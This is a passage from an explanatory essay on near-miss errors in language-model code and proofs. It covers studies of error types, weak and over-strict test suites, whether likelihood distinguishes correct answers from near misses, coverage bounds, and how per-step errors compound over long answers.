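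Even 6.8% may be too high. Wei and colleagues' example of an off-by-one error is a program that fills in missing contest scores without checking them against the permitted maximum, which looks more like a missing corner case.

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar ranking with 19 models. They used a language model to generate 492 problems by altering existing ones, for instance by changing a rule or combining two tasks. They also prompted language models to sort the failures by type. Indexing errors were among the least common types, while problem-modelling errors, which involve choosing the wrong kind of method, were among the most common.

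In one of their problems, the program must remove exactly *k* numbers from a list so that the rest can form a palindrome in which odd and even numbers alternate. GPT-4o and a Gemini model reduced this to counting odd and even numbers, and ignored the requirement that the values read the same in both directions. Zheng and colleagues say models generally tend to fall back on the solution to the original, simpler problem. Labels from a language model are weaker evidence than hand debugging, but here the two methods agree.

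In a third check, *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested how well seven models, including GPT-5, could write 400 Python classes taken from open-source projects. A class groups data with the functions that use it. The models scored 84–89% on ClassEval, an older benchmark of 100 handmade class-writing tasks, but only 25–34% on the classes from real projects.

Across both sets, 43.8% of the errors were AttributeErrors, which Python raises when code tries to use an attribute that an object does not have. At most 5.6% were IndexErrors, which usually mean that code used a position outside a list. Some off-by-one errors would instead produce a wrong value and fail an assertion, which checks the result. But even if every assertion failure were an off-by-one error, IndexErrors and assertion failures together would make up only about 24% of the errors. These figures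 count failures across test cases, so a single missing attribute can be counted several times.

The next table compares these results with those from *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of open-source patches. A patch is a proposed change to existing code.

| Study | Language and models | Errors counted | Indexing or off-by-one | Largest class |
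|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | C++; DeepSeek-R1 | Errors in 75 failed contest programs | About 6.8% | Design errors, 28.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 19 models | Failures on altered contest problems | Among the smallest | Modelling errors among the largest |
| Nogueira and colleagues | C, C++, Java, Rust; seven models | About 44,400 compilation and runtime errors, standard prompt | 13% out of bounds | Mismatched types, 23% |
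| Rahman and colleagues | Python; seven models | Failures across test cases | At most 5.6% IndexError | AttributeError, 43.8% |
| Chong and colleagues | C; GPT-4o | 143 wrong patches | No separate class | Wrong solution, 53% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, partly because the programming language affects which errors are visible. Arithmetic overflow, where a number grows too large for its type, causes 44% of the runtime errors in Rust but about 5% or less in the other three languages. Rust's debug mode stops a program on overflow, while the others usually continue with a wrong number. Still, off-by-one errors do not dominate in any of the studies that looked beyond crashes. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the mix of errors may be different today.

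### How many failures are near misses?

The error classes give a rough idea of how often faulty contest programs are near misses. Design errors, which are 28.6% of the total, are probably far misses, because Wei and colleagues say they usually need substantial changes to the algorithm. About 35% are errors in boundaries, conditions, data types, syntax and input or output, and most of these can be fixed locally. Errors specific to one type of algorithm could be near or far misses.

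These percentages are shares of errors, though, and a program can have more than one error. The published figures are all consistent with a total of 161 errors, which would be about two per failed program. A program that has an off-by-one error but also misreads the problem is not a near miss.

Fixing a missing import often doesn't make a program correct. In one of Nogueira and colleagues' examples, GPT-4.1-mini used the type `uint32_t` in a C++ program without the line `#include <cstdint>`, so the program did not compile. Adding that line fixes the import error. But when models received the error message and up to two more attempts, only 12.4% of the programs with missing imports went on to pass every test. In another 68.0%, the import error disappeared but the program still failed. This suggests that many of these programs had a second fault from the start, although the models could have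 introduced new mistakes while rewriting.

Wei and colleagues had more success with repairs. After diagnosing each failure, they gave R1 prompts aimed at the specific errors, and the number of accepted programs rose from 5 to 46. But some of those prompts asked for a new algorithm, and when a program stayed wrong, R1 rewrote it afresh. The 41 additional successes therefore include programs that were far from correct, which R1 replaced rather than repaired.

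In open-source maintenance, by contrast, the program already exists and usually needs only a small change. Chong and colleagues took 212 real single-function changes from eight C projects. The median bug fix was four lines long. They gave three models the original file and a description of the change, with one attempt each, and two doctoral students inspected the results.

Of GPT-4o's 212 patches, 69 were judged correct. Of the 143 wrong ones, 76 attempted the task and got it wrong, 29 used names that did not exist, 15 changed nothing, 14 were partial fixes and nine deleted unrelated code. The partial fixes are the clearest near misses. In the libhl project, for instance, a function failed to release memory in two places, and GPT-4o corrected only one.

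A file with a four-line bug is already a near miss, and an empty patch leaves it unchanged. So in maintenance work a wrong answer can be very close to a right one simply because the starting code was, whereas in a contest the model has to produce the nearly correct code itself.

A model can also struggle to find a repair that needs only a small edit. In the Collections-C project, a function returned the wrong element, and the fix was to change `buffer[index]` to `buffer[p]`. The prompt said that the correct element was at index `p`. GPT-4o used `p` but also rewrote the line that calculates it, introducing a variable that does not exist. The new code did not compile, and it would have picked the wrong element even if it had compiled. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might well manage this change.

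### How a test suite samples a specification

A specification covers every permitted input, while a test suite checks only a few of them. The faulty leap-year function, which tests only whether a year divides by 4, is wrong for 3 years in every 400. If a tester draws *n* years at random from the 400-year cycle, each draw misses the bug with probability 397/400, so they all miss it with probability (397/400)^*n*. For 100 years this is

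(397/400)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47

A suite of 100 random tests would therefore miss the bug almost half the time. Catching it with 95% probability takes 398 random tests, nearly as many as there are years in the cycle. Testing 100 different years, chosen at random without repeats, still leaves a 42% chance of missing it. Testing every year from 1901 to 2099 would not catch it, because the function is right for all of them.

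If a bug affects a share *p* of inputs, *n* random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a bug that affects one input in a million, 100 tests miss it 99.99% of the time.

The size of the fix a bug needs doesn't determine the share of inputs on which the code fails. Changing one word in the correct leap-year test, `or` to `and`, makes the function find no leap years, so it is wrong for 97 years in every 400. Ten tests on random years would miss this bug only about 6% of the time. Tests are good at catching near misses like this one, but not those that fail only on rare inputs.

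Choosing the inputs carefully works much better than adding random ones. One method is to divide the possible inputs into groups that the specification treats differently, then test at least one from each. The Gregorian rule has four groups: years not divisible by 4, years divisible by 4 but not 100, years divisible by 100 but not 400, and years divisible by 400. Testing 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 always catches the faulty function. But a tester who had forgotten the century rule would probably leave out 1900.

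Zheng and colleagues measured how much different kinds of test contribute. Each problem had 20 random tests, 20 adversarial tests (including extreme values and inputs designed to expose slow algorithms), and 10 small but tricky corner cases. They recalculated each model's score without one of the three groups. For o4-mini at its high setting, removing the 20 random tests raised the score by 2.5 points, while removing the 10 corner cases raised it by 10.2. Corner cases mattered more than random tests in 20 of the 21 model configurations.

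These figures also give a rough measure of near misses. A program that fails only when the corner cases are included has passed the other 40 tests. The table compares the number of such programs with each model's total failures.

| Model | Passed all tests | Failed | Failed only on corner cases | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 70.3% | 29.7% | 10.2% | 34% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 67.7% | 32.3% | 8.9% | 28% |
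| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6% | 38.4% | 9.3% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.6% | 44.4% | 7.3% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 84.6% | 6.4% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 5.5% | 94.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A program that fails only on corner cases may still need a large repair, since handling them can require a new method. Because stronger models' failures were much more often confined to corner cases, weak tests may miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. The trend isn't perfectly regular. Qwen3-235B passed 53.5% of the problems, fewer than DeepSeek-R1, but a larger share of its failures (29%) were confined to corner cases.

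*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, the best-known demonstration that more tests lower scores. EvalPlus adds many tests to HumanEval, a popular set of 164 short programming problems. According to Rahman and colleagues, the added tests reduced pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs is correct, by 19.3–28.9%. Scores fell because the original tests had accepted many wrong programs.

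### Wrong patches that pass

Weak tests are a problem in real projects too. Chong and colleagues were able to run the projects' own test suites on 143 GPT-4o patches from seven projects, and 124 passed. The inspectors judged only 60 patches from those projects correct, so at least 64 of the passing patches were wrong.

The most extreme case was FFmpeg, a large project for processing audio and video. GPT-4o wrote 75 patches for it, and the inspectors judged only 10 correct. The researchers tested 56 of the 75, and all 56 passed. At least 46 of those were wrong, so the false acceptance rate for this group was 100%.

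Many of the original fixes came without a new test for the bug, so the suite checked only that everything else still worked. A patch that changes nothing passes such a suite. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, in which models fix real issues from open-source projects, avoid this problem because they include tests that fail until the issue is fixed.

Twelve of GPT-4o's 14 partial fixes were also for FFmpeg. A researcher who relied on FFmpeg's test results would have found no near misses there.

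Maintainers can have reasons to refuse a patch that meets its specification. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, ran static analysis, which examines code without executing it, on Claude Opus 4.8's answers to 600 tasks. It flagged defects in about two thirds of the answers and security problems in about a third. The researchers had chosen tasks prone to such problems, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. In their wider study, the flagged defects also included unused parameters, which are untidy but do not make a program give wrong answers. Figures like these therefore measure code quality, not how many programs are wrong.

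### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also be stricter than the specification, or wrong. In one of Chong and colleagues' tasks, the models had to write a function that returns the number of elements in a JSON object, or 0 if its input is not a JSON object. The human programmer's version returned −1 for input that was not a JSON object. All three models followed the prompt and wrote code to return 0. Their functions failed to compile for other reasons, but a test based on the human version would have rejected even a correct function.

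OpenAI found this fault in SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems that many developers had used to compare models. Its February 2026 audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole set. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, to be broken.

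The 59.4% does not apply to the benchmark as a whole, because OpenAI deliberately examined problems with many failures. A flawed test can cause failures, so problems with low scores are more likely to be flawed. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale. Experts who reviewed 113 of their generated problems found 98.2% valid and about two invalid, but they found nine invalid among 115 problems that no model had solved.

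Automatically generated tests can also be wrong. When Zheng and colleagues tried their method on an existing set of problems, 94.5% of the generated tests were correct. If every test independently had a 5.5% chance of being wrong, only about 6% of 50-test suites would be free of errors. But o4-mini passed 70% of the problems, so the wrong tests are probably concentrated in a minority of problems, where they could reject almost every correct program.

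Weak tests and over-strict tests distort a count of near misses in opposite directions, and their errors can cancel out in the overall score. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct, 12 are near misses and 28 are far misses. The test suite accepts six of the near misses and rejects six of the correct programs. The score still matches the true rate of 60%, but the 40 rejected programs include only six of the 12 near misses.

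The rejected programs also include six correct ones. Someone who trusts the tests and sorts the rejected programs by appearance will probably call those near misses too, since almost everything in them looks right. That brings the count back to 12, the true number, but half of those programs are correct. To identify the real near misses, someone has to read the accepted programs as well as the rejected ones. Chong and colleagues did that for 212 or slightly fewer small patches per model, but it would be a huge job for a study the size of Nogueira and colleagues'.

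## Whether likelihood can tell a correct text from a nearly correct one

A language model computes probabilities as it writes each answer, so getting them takes no extra work, unlike a careful reading by hand. If correct texts had clearly higher likelihoods than near misses, people could tell them apart without a test suite or a referee. The model would also rarely write near misses.

### One token in two thousand

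For an answer of *H* tokens, the cross-entropy loss per token is

L = −(1/H) × [ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})]

Suppose a 2,000-token proof depends on one symbol, a `<` that must not be `<=`. One model gives the right symbol a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.5, but their probabilities match on every other token. The loss on that symbol is 0.010 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) for the first model and 0.693 for the second. Averaged over 2,000 tokens, the difference is about 0.0003 nats per token. But the second model is only about half as likely to produce a correct proof, assuming neither model goes back to correct a wrong symbol.

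A harmless change can raise the loss by the same amount. Suppose the token is the word "hence", and the second model gives half its probability to "thus". The loss again rises by 0.683 nats in total, but the proof is just as likely to be correct. Small gains in predicting style can also outweigh the increase in loss from the decisive symbol. If better predictions of phrasing lowered a model's loss by 0.01 nats per token, its loss on the proof would fall by 20 nats, about 29 times the increase from the symbol. A developer choosing between models by average loss could easily pick the one that gets the symbol wrong half the time.

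This affects the optimiser less than the developer. At each token, a training step raises the correct token's raw score (its logit) in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. That factor is 0.5 for the doubtful symbol and 0.01 for a token already at probability 0.99, so the increase is fifty times larger for the doubtful symbol. Averaging scales both down equally. But the decisive symbol shares the update with all the other uncertain tokens, and in ordinary prose most of those are choices of wording.

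Wu and colleagues tested a new training objective that concentrates more probability on the true next token, using models of up to 20 billion parameters. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, ended up about equally low under the old and new objectives, but after a second stage of training, the models trained with the new objective did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. So models with similar average loss can differ in how often they are right, and the choice of objective seems to account for part of the difference. The experiment did not count near misses.

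### Many near misses against one correct text

A correct text can be more likely than any single near miss but less likely than all the near misses combined. Suppose a program has one correct version, with probability 0.4, and 30 near misses, with probability 0.02 each (the numbers are invented). The correct version is 20 times as likely as any near miss, so ranking by likelihood puts it first. But the near misses have a combined probability of 0.6, so 60% of samples are wrong. If each near miss first differs from the correct text at a different token, the right token still has a probability of at least 95% at every one of those points.

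One remedy is to raise each whole text's probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescale the results to sum to 1, which sharpens the distribution. Temperature does this token by token, which generally gives a different distribution. With α = 2, the correct program has a weight of 0.16 before rescaling and the 30 near misses have a total of 0.012, so accuracy rises from 40% to 93%.

Suppose there are 100 correct ways to write the program, each with probability 0.004. Unsharpened samples are still right 40% of the time, but each near miss is now five times as likely as any single correct version. Sharpening with α = 2 cuts accuracy to 12%. Proofs may be closer to this second case because a correct proof can be worded in many ways, although a wrong proof can be too.

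Zenn and Geiping (2026) show in *When are likely answers right?* that, as α rises, accuracy on a prompt changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-likelihood among the answers to that prompt. Sharpening therefore helps only if the likelier answers tend to be correct.

They then measured this on six benchmarks, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. When they compared answers to different questions in the same benchmark, accuracy usually rose with likelihood. The link was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where one model's correlation was nearly perfect. But they calculated that correlation from the averages of ten groups of answers. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so the correlation overstates how well likelihood predicts whether any one answer is correct.

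The link between likelihood and correctness mostly disappeared among repeated answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each prompt. The average correlation was positive on MATH500, but on every other benchmark, including HumanEval's short programming problems, the correlations were spread evenly around zero. Giving likelier answers more weight in a vote often did worse than counting every answer equally.

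A plausible explanation is that likelihood differs between questions largely because some questions are easier than others. Among answers to the same question, difficulty is fixed, but likelihood still varies with wording and length as well as correctness. A longer answer tends to have a lower likelihood because more probabilities are multiplied together. Style also matters, and Improta and colleagues found that statistical predictability separates AI-written from human-written code.

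Zenn and Geiping also found a more positive correlation between likelihood and correctness on prompts that the model usually answered correctly. So likelihood is least useful for picking the right answer on hard prompts, where people need the most help. Their study used small models that did not reason at length before answering, and some of the wrong answers were far from correct. Testing near misses alone requires pairs of texts that differ by one small edit.

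### Bugs and their fixes

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) uses such pairs from the history of open-source Java projects. It covers 16,899 single-statement bugs, each with the fix that programmers later made. Bugs of this kind occur about once in every 1,600 lines of human code. The researchers gave several models the code before each bug and compared each completion with the bug and its fix.

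The largest version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. In the other 10,180 cases it wrote something else. The researchers inspected 401 of these by hand and found that about 90% were wrong in some other way.

Codex reproduced two bugs for every fix it wrote, but every test case was a place where a programmer had actually made the mistake, and the surrounding code may well have made that mistake more likely. The ratio therefore does not mean that Codex wrote more wrong lines than right ones in general. Programmers had taken a median of 265 commits, or saved changes, to fix the bugs that Codex reproduced, compared with 106 in the cases where Codex wrote the fix, so the reproduced bugs may be mistakes that look right to people as well.

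Jesse and colleagues found that lines matching bugs and lines matching fixes had similar likelihoods, and concluded that such bugs would be hard to detect. But Codex had generated all of these lines itself, at different places in different programs. A model mostly generates lines that it assigns high likelihood, so the two groups were bound to look fairly similar. Scoring the bug and the fix after the same preceding code is a fairer comparison.

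In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used several open models to score the bug and the fix in each of the same 16,899 pairs. They also checked whether each version appeared in the Stack v2, a large public code collection the models had trained on. The next table shows how often the fix scored better than the bug on perplexity and on the probability of the least likely token in the statement.

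| Version found in the training code | StarCoder2-7B, perplexity | StarCoder2-7B, least likely token | SmolLM3, perplexity | SmolLM3, least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 62% | 68% | 54% | 72% |
| Only the bug | 44% | 78% | 44% | 79% |
| Both | 51% | 73% | 49% | 77% |
| Neither | 57% | 76% | 56% | 79% |

The table leaves out Mellum-4B because its published figures conflict. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the two measures should always favour the same version, but their totals for Mellum differ.

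Ranking by perplexity put the fix ahead of the bug about half the time, and slightly less often when only the bug was in the training code. The fix ranked higher about three times in four when the versions were compared by their least likely token. We would expect this from the arithmetic of the 2,000-token proof, since a buggy statement often contains one especially unlikely token, and averaging dilutes its effect.

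The least likely token is still a doubtful guide to correctness. It favoured the fix more often when the training code contained only the bug than when it contained only the fix, the opposite of what one would expect. Length may explain part of this, because a longer statement has more chances to contain an unlikely token. For StarCoder2-7B, the fix was the longer version in 59% of the fix-only pairs, compared with 48% of the bug-only pairs.

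When Al-Kaswan and colleagues drew five completions for each pair, the models also reproduced the bug more often than the fix, whichever versions were in the training code. They suggest that the learned probabilities favour the fix but that sampling can still produce the bug. That seems incomplete, because sampling picks the likelier token more often, so the token leading to the bug must often have been the likelier one where the two versions first differ. Exact matching may add to the gap, since fixes tend to be longer and so are harder to reproduce word for word. Comparing the two probabilities at the first differing token would be a more direct test.

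The models generally gave a higher likelihood to the fix than to the bug when the bug was a wrong operator, but they favored the bug when it involved a unary operator, such as the `!` that means "not", even if only the fix was in the training code. That category was small, but it matters here because a missing `!` is a one-character near miss.

Evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. In the 2023 study, the ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 to 1.30 as CodeGen models grew from 350 million to 16 billion parameters. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw little difference between StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), GPT-4o completed 32.4% of bug-prone snippets correctly, and reproduced the known bug exactly in 27.8% and closely in another 5.9%. It produced roughly one bug per correct completion, compared with two for Codex, though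 the tests differed. All of these models are much weaker than the best current ones.

### What a perfect fit would achieve

These measurements come from imperfect models. There is a strong argument that a perfect model would not have the problem, because log loss is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

Suppose that, after some piece of code, 70% of the training texts continue with `and` while 30% end the line. If a model gives probability *q* to `and`, its expected loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). That is 0.693 nats at *q* = 0.5, 0.765 at *q* = 0.9, and lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.611. For whole texts, with training distribution *p* and model *q*, the general statement is

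expected loss = entropy(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of ln(*p*/*q*) over texts drawn from *p*. It is never negative and is zero only when the model matches the training distribution exactly. If the training distribution contained no near misses, the model with the lowest possible loss would never write them.

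The training objective does not favour near misses at its minimum. They must come from the model falling short of that minimum, from mistakes in the training text, or from the difference between imitating text and being correct.

In practice, a model always falls short of an exact match, which Kalai and colleagues note would need a prohibitively large amount of data. The model may also be too limited. They illustrate this with a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the two before it. The openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each. If the two openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. A model that can use earlier words avoids this one-word error without any change to the loss.

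A model that fits its training text more closely also reproduces the mistakes in that text more faithfully. If the 30% of programmers who ended the line early were writing a bug, a model that fit the text perfectly would write that bug in 30% of samples. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of the files in the Stack v2 are copies of code that has a newer version, and that about 17% of those newer versions fix bugs. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 3% of the files contain a bug that someone has already fixed elsewhere.

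Copying cannot fully explain why models write these bugs, though. A search of the Stack v2 found neither version of the code for 67% of the bug–fix pairs, and models still wrote the bug more often than the fix in those cases. When the search found only one version, it was twice as likely to be the fix.

A model imitates text in context, so the prompt can change which mistakes it makes. When Jesse and colleagues added an automatically written comment before the faulty line, Codex produced 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes. Those comments described the correct code, so they may have revealed the fix. But comments that described the buggy code also lowered the ratio of bugs to fixes, from 1.96 to about 1.6, possibly because commented code in the training data is better.

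A model that imitates human writing can also produce incorrect text even when people write no mistakes. If a theorem has no known proof, the most likely continuation of the word "Proof" is whatever a person would plausibly write there.

Trauger and Tewari show that imitating human text and minimizing 0-1 loss require different ways of producing text. They call a decoding method consistent for a goal if its results approach the best possible as the model's probabilities approach the true ones. Random sampling is consistent for imitation. Under 0-1 loss, the best method must always return a most probable text, but a method that always returns the same text fails completely at imitation whenever people could have written more than one.

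Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable text. Suppose one opening has probability 0.6 and leads to two equally likely endings, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and ends with a text of probability 0.3, missing the one with 0.4.

These results assume a model with exactly the right next-token probabilities, which no real model of proofs or code has. The loss also allows only one reference answer, so the best output under it can be wrong. In the example with 100 correct wordings, the best output is a near miss, because each near miss has probability 0.02 and each correct wording has only 0.004.

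### How hard validity is to classify

Kalai and colleagues' bound connects errors in generated text to the yes-or-no question of whether a given text is valid. It extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which showed that models that predict well can be expected to sometimes state falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. The newer bound concerns how well a model fits a distribution over whole texts, so it doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time.

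The bound is useful only if the miscalibration term δ is small. This term is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text whose likelihood under the model exceeds the threshold. The model can be adjusted by multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor *s* and rescaling the total to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of the loss with respect to *s* at *s* = 1. If the slope were not zero, a small change in *s* would lower the loss, so training should remove the miscalibration if the model is flexible enough to make that change. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and can bring the miscalibration back.

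The bound is weak for near misses. For the program with one correct version at probability 0.4 and 30 near misses at 0.02 each, suppose there are a million plausible wrong programs in total. The threshold is then one in a million. The correct program is above it, but so are all 30 near misses, so the classifier wrongly accepts them.

However, the classifier's test draws wrong programs at random from the whole million, only 30 of which are near misses, so the classifier is wrong in just 0.0015% of cases. In this example δ is zero, so the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 0.003%, while the model's actual error rate is 60%. The bound is much stronger for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

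If the only wrong programs are instead the 30 near misses, the threshold rises to 1/30, which separates the correct program from all of them. The model gives the texts above the threshold a probability of 0.4, while their probability in error-free training text would be 1. With δ at 0.6, the bound guarantees nothing.

But this also means that training could lower the loss just by sharpening the distribution. If the same pattern held across many prompts, a well-trained base model should already have sharpened it. If such a model still produces near misses, likelihood probably doesn't separate them so neatly from correct answers, which fits the weak correlations that Zenn and Geiping found among answers to the same prompt.

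The theorem assumes error-free training text. This is false for code, but Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data to make the output worse, so it does not weaken their conclusion. The number of valid answers is a bigger problem for proofs and code. When the theorem covers several prompts, its bound subtracts a ratio, the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. A proof can have an astronomical number of valid wordings and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a set containing both makes the ratio so large that the bound gives no information.

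### Why coverage can survive a large loss

*The Coverage Principle* sets a lower standard than separating correct texts from near misses, since repeated sampling only has to find one good text. With *p* as the training distribution and *q* as the model, Chen and colleagues define

Cov_N = probability, for a text y drawn from p, that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N

Despite its name, coverage is better when it is lower, because it measures failures. Suppose the training distribution contains three correct proofs of a theorem, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001, and the rest of its probability goes to near misses. The ratios of training probability to model probability are 1.2, 6 and 100, so Cov₂ is 0.4, Cov₁₀ is 0.1 and Cov₁₀₀₀ is zero. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by training probability, which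 is about 1.1 nats. It combines small and large shortfalls in one number, while coverage counts only the large ones.

The KL divergence of a whole answer also grows with length, because it adds up the divergence at every token. A gap of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens and 20 nats over 2,000. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

To guarantee from this that Cov_N is at most 0.5, *N* would need to be about 60,000 for the shorter answer and 6 × 10¹⁷ for the longer one. If the true requirement were anything like that, repeated sampling would be infeasible for long proofs.

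Chen and colleagues prove that the divergence can grow with length even for a very simple one-parameter family of models. After training on *n* examples of *H* tokens, it can be at least *H*/4*n* with probability at least one quarter. But a large divergence can come from a small share of texts. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the training distribution. A sample of 1,000 training examples will miss it 37% of the time, and a model fitted only to the observed frequencies will then give it probability zero. The divergence is then infinite, even though the model covers the other 99.9% of answers well.

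The main theorem generalizes this observation. On any training example that the model makes at least 1,000 times less likely than the true distribution does, the model's loss is higher than the true distribution's by at least ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Training selects the model that gives the examples the highest total likelihood, so its total loss can be no higher than the true distribution's. The model must therefore make up at least 6.9 nats for each example it underrates this way by fitting other examples better than the true distribution does.

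Statistical theory limits how much a model can gain in this way, and the limit depends on how varied the possible models are. Dividing the limit by 6.9 gives the maximum number of failures. With a larger *N*, each failure uses up more of the limit, so fewer are possible. The full bound has a second term for rare answers that the training sample missed, and this term does not shrink in the same way. The argument does not need the divergence over the whole answer to be small.

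For a simplified class of language models, Chen and colleagues replace the length of an answer with a measure of how many tokens are "pivotal", meaning hard to predict from the text before them. A 2,000-token proof with only 20 decisive steps would then count as fairly short, as long as most of the remaining text is predictable.

The theorem describes the best-fitting model, which an optimiser may not find. Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass through the data with plain stochastic gradient descent, a basic training method that takes one small step per example, can still leave coverage dependent on length. Rescaling the steps by the size of the gradient removes this dependence in their simplified models.

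The theorem also assumes that some model in the class matches the true distribution exactly. This is a reasonable approximation for routine code, which usually follows from the preceding text, but it is much less plausible for research proofs, where the next line may depend on months of work that the author never wrote down. Without this assumption, coverage can stay poor however much data there is.

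A model with good coverage can also produce many near misses. Suppose a model assigns every correct program one hundredth of the probability it has in the training distribution, and assigns the other 99% to near misses. Cov_N is then zero for every *N* above 100, so a few hundred samples would very probably include a correct program. But about 99% of the samples would be near misses, and each of them could be more likely than any correct program. If they were, choosing the most likely sample would return a near miss almost every time.

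## How small error rates add up over a long answer

Sampling a model many times can find a correct proof only if the model sometimes gets through a whole proof without a fatal mistake. Longer answers have more places to make one. The simplest model of this treats an answer as *n* steps, each of which is right with the same probability *q*, whatever happened at the other steps. The first two steps are then both right with probability *q* × *q*, and all *n* are right with probability

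P(all correct) = qⁿ

| Reliability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 steps |

Cutting the per-step error rate to a tenth lets a model write an answer about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it raises the chance of getting a 1,000-step answer right from almost zero to more than a third.

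Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that errors add up in autoregressive models, which write one token after another. One of his slides for a debate in March 2023 was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He pictured all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers in a small part of it. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the text out of that part, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

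LeCun's *e* covers only tokens that take the answer outside the set of correct answers, so writing "thus" for "hence" doesn't count as an error. The errors also don't have to be independent. If *e*ₜ is the chance that the token at position *t* takes the answer outside that set, given that no earlier token did, the chance of a correct answer is exactly (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ).

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the error rate *e* is the same at every step. The chance of failure is at most the sum of the error rates *e*ₜ at each step, so a long answer can still be reliable if that sum stays small. The formula also applies to people. A mathematician who makes one slip in every 1,000 lines would almost never write a 10,000-line proof without a slip, but mathematicians reread their work and correct it.

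### Where the mistakes fall

Most steps in a proof carry very little risk. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, of which 20 are decisive and 95% reliable, while the other 980 never fail. The average reliability is 99.9% per step, and the proof succeeds 36% of the time, almost exactly as the simple model predicts. But adding another 1,000 routine steps leaves the chance of success at 36%, whereas the simple model predicts a fall to 14%.

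Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a similar objection to (1 − *e*)ⁿ. They cite studies in which only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. They expect the success rate to fall more slowly than the formula predicts, and to stop falling once the number of decisive tokens reaches a ceiling.

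The percentages alone don't establish this. If 5% of tokens are decisive at any length, doubling the length doubles the number of decisive tokens, and success still falls exponentially, though 20 times more slowly. Success falls more slowly than exponentially only if decisive tokens become a smaller share of the answer as it grows. That is plausible for repetitive code but doubtful for a proof that needs a new idea in every section. A token can also make the whole answer wrong without depending on distant context, as the `or` in the leap-year test does.

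Weak evidence suggests that mistakes cluster where a model is unsure. In *Cautious Next Token Prediction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled extra continuations only when the model's next-token probabilities were widely spread, and kept the continuation with the lowest perplexity. On 200 problems from the MATH benchmark, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 41.5% to 47.1% using three times as many tokens. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at every step, reached 48.0% using five times as many. Extra sampling at uncertain points therefore achieved most of beam search's gain, although 200 problems is a small test.

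Mistakes also cluster by problem. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 90% of problems but is only 99% reliable per step on the rest. Its average reliability is again 99.9%, but over 1,000 steps it succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. It solves all the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones, so sampling again rarely helps with a problem it has already failed.

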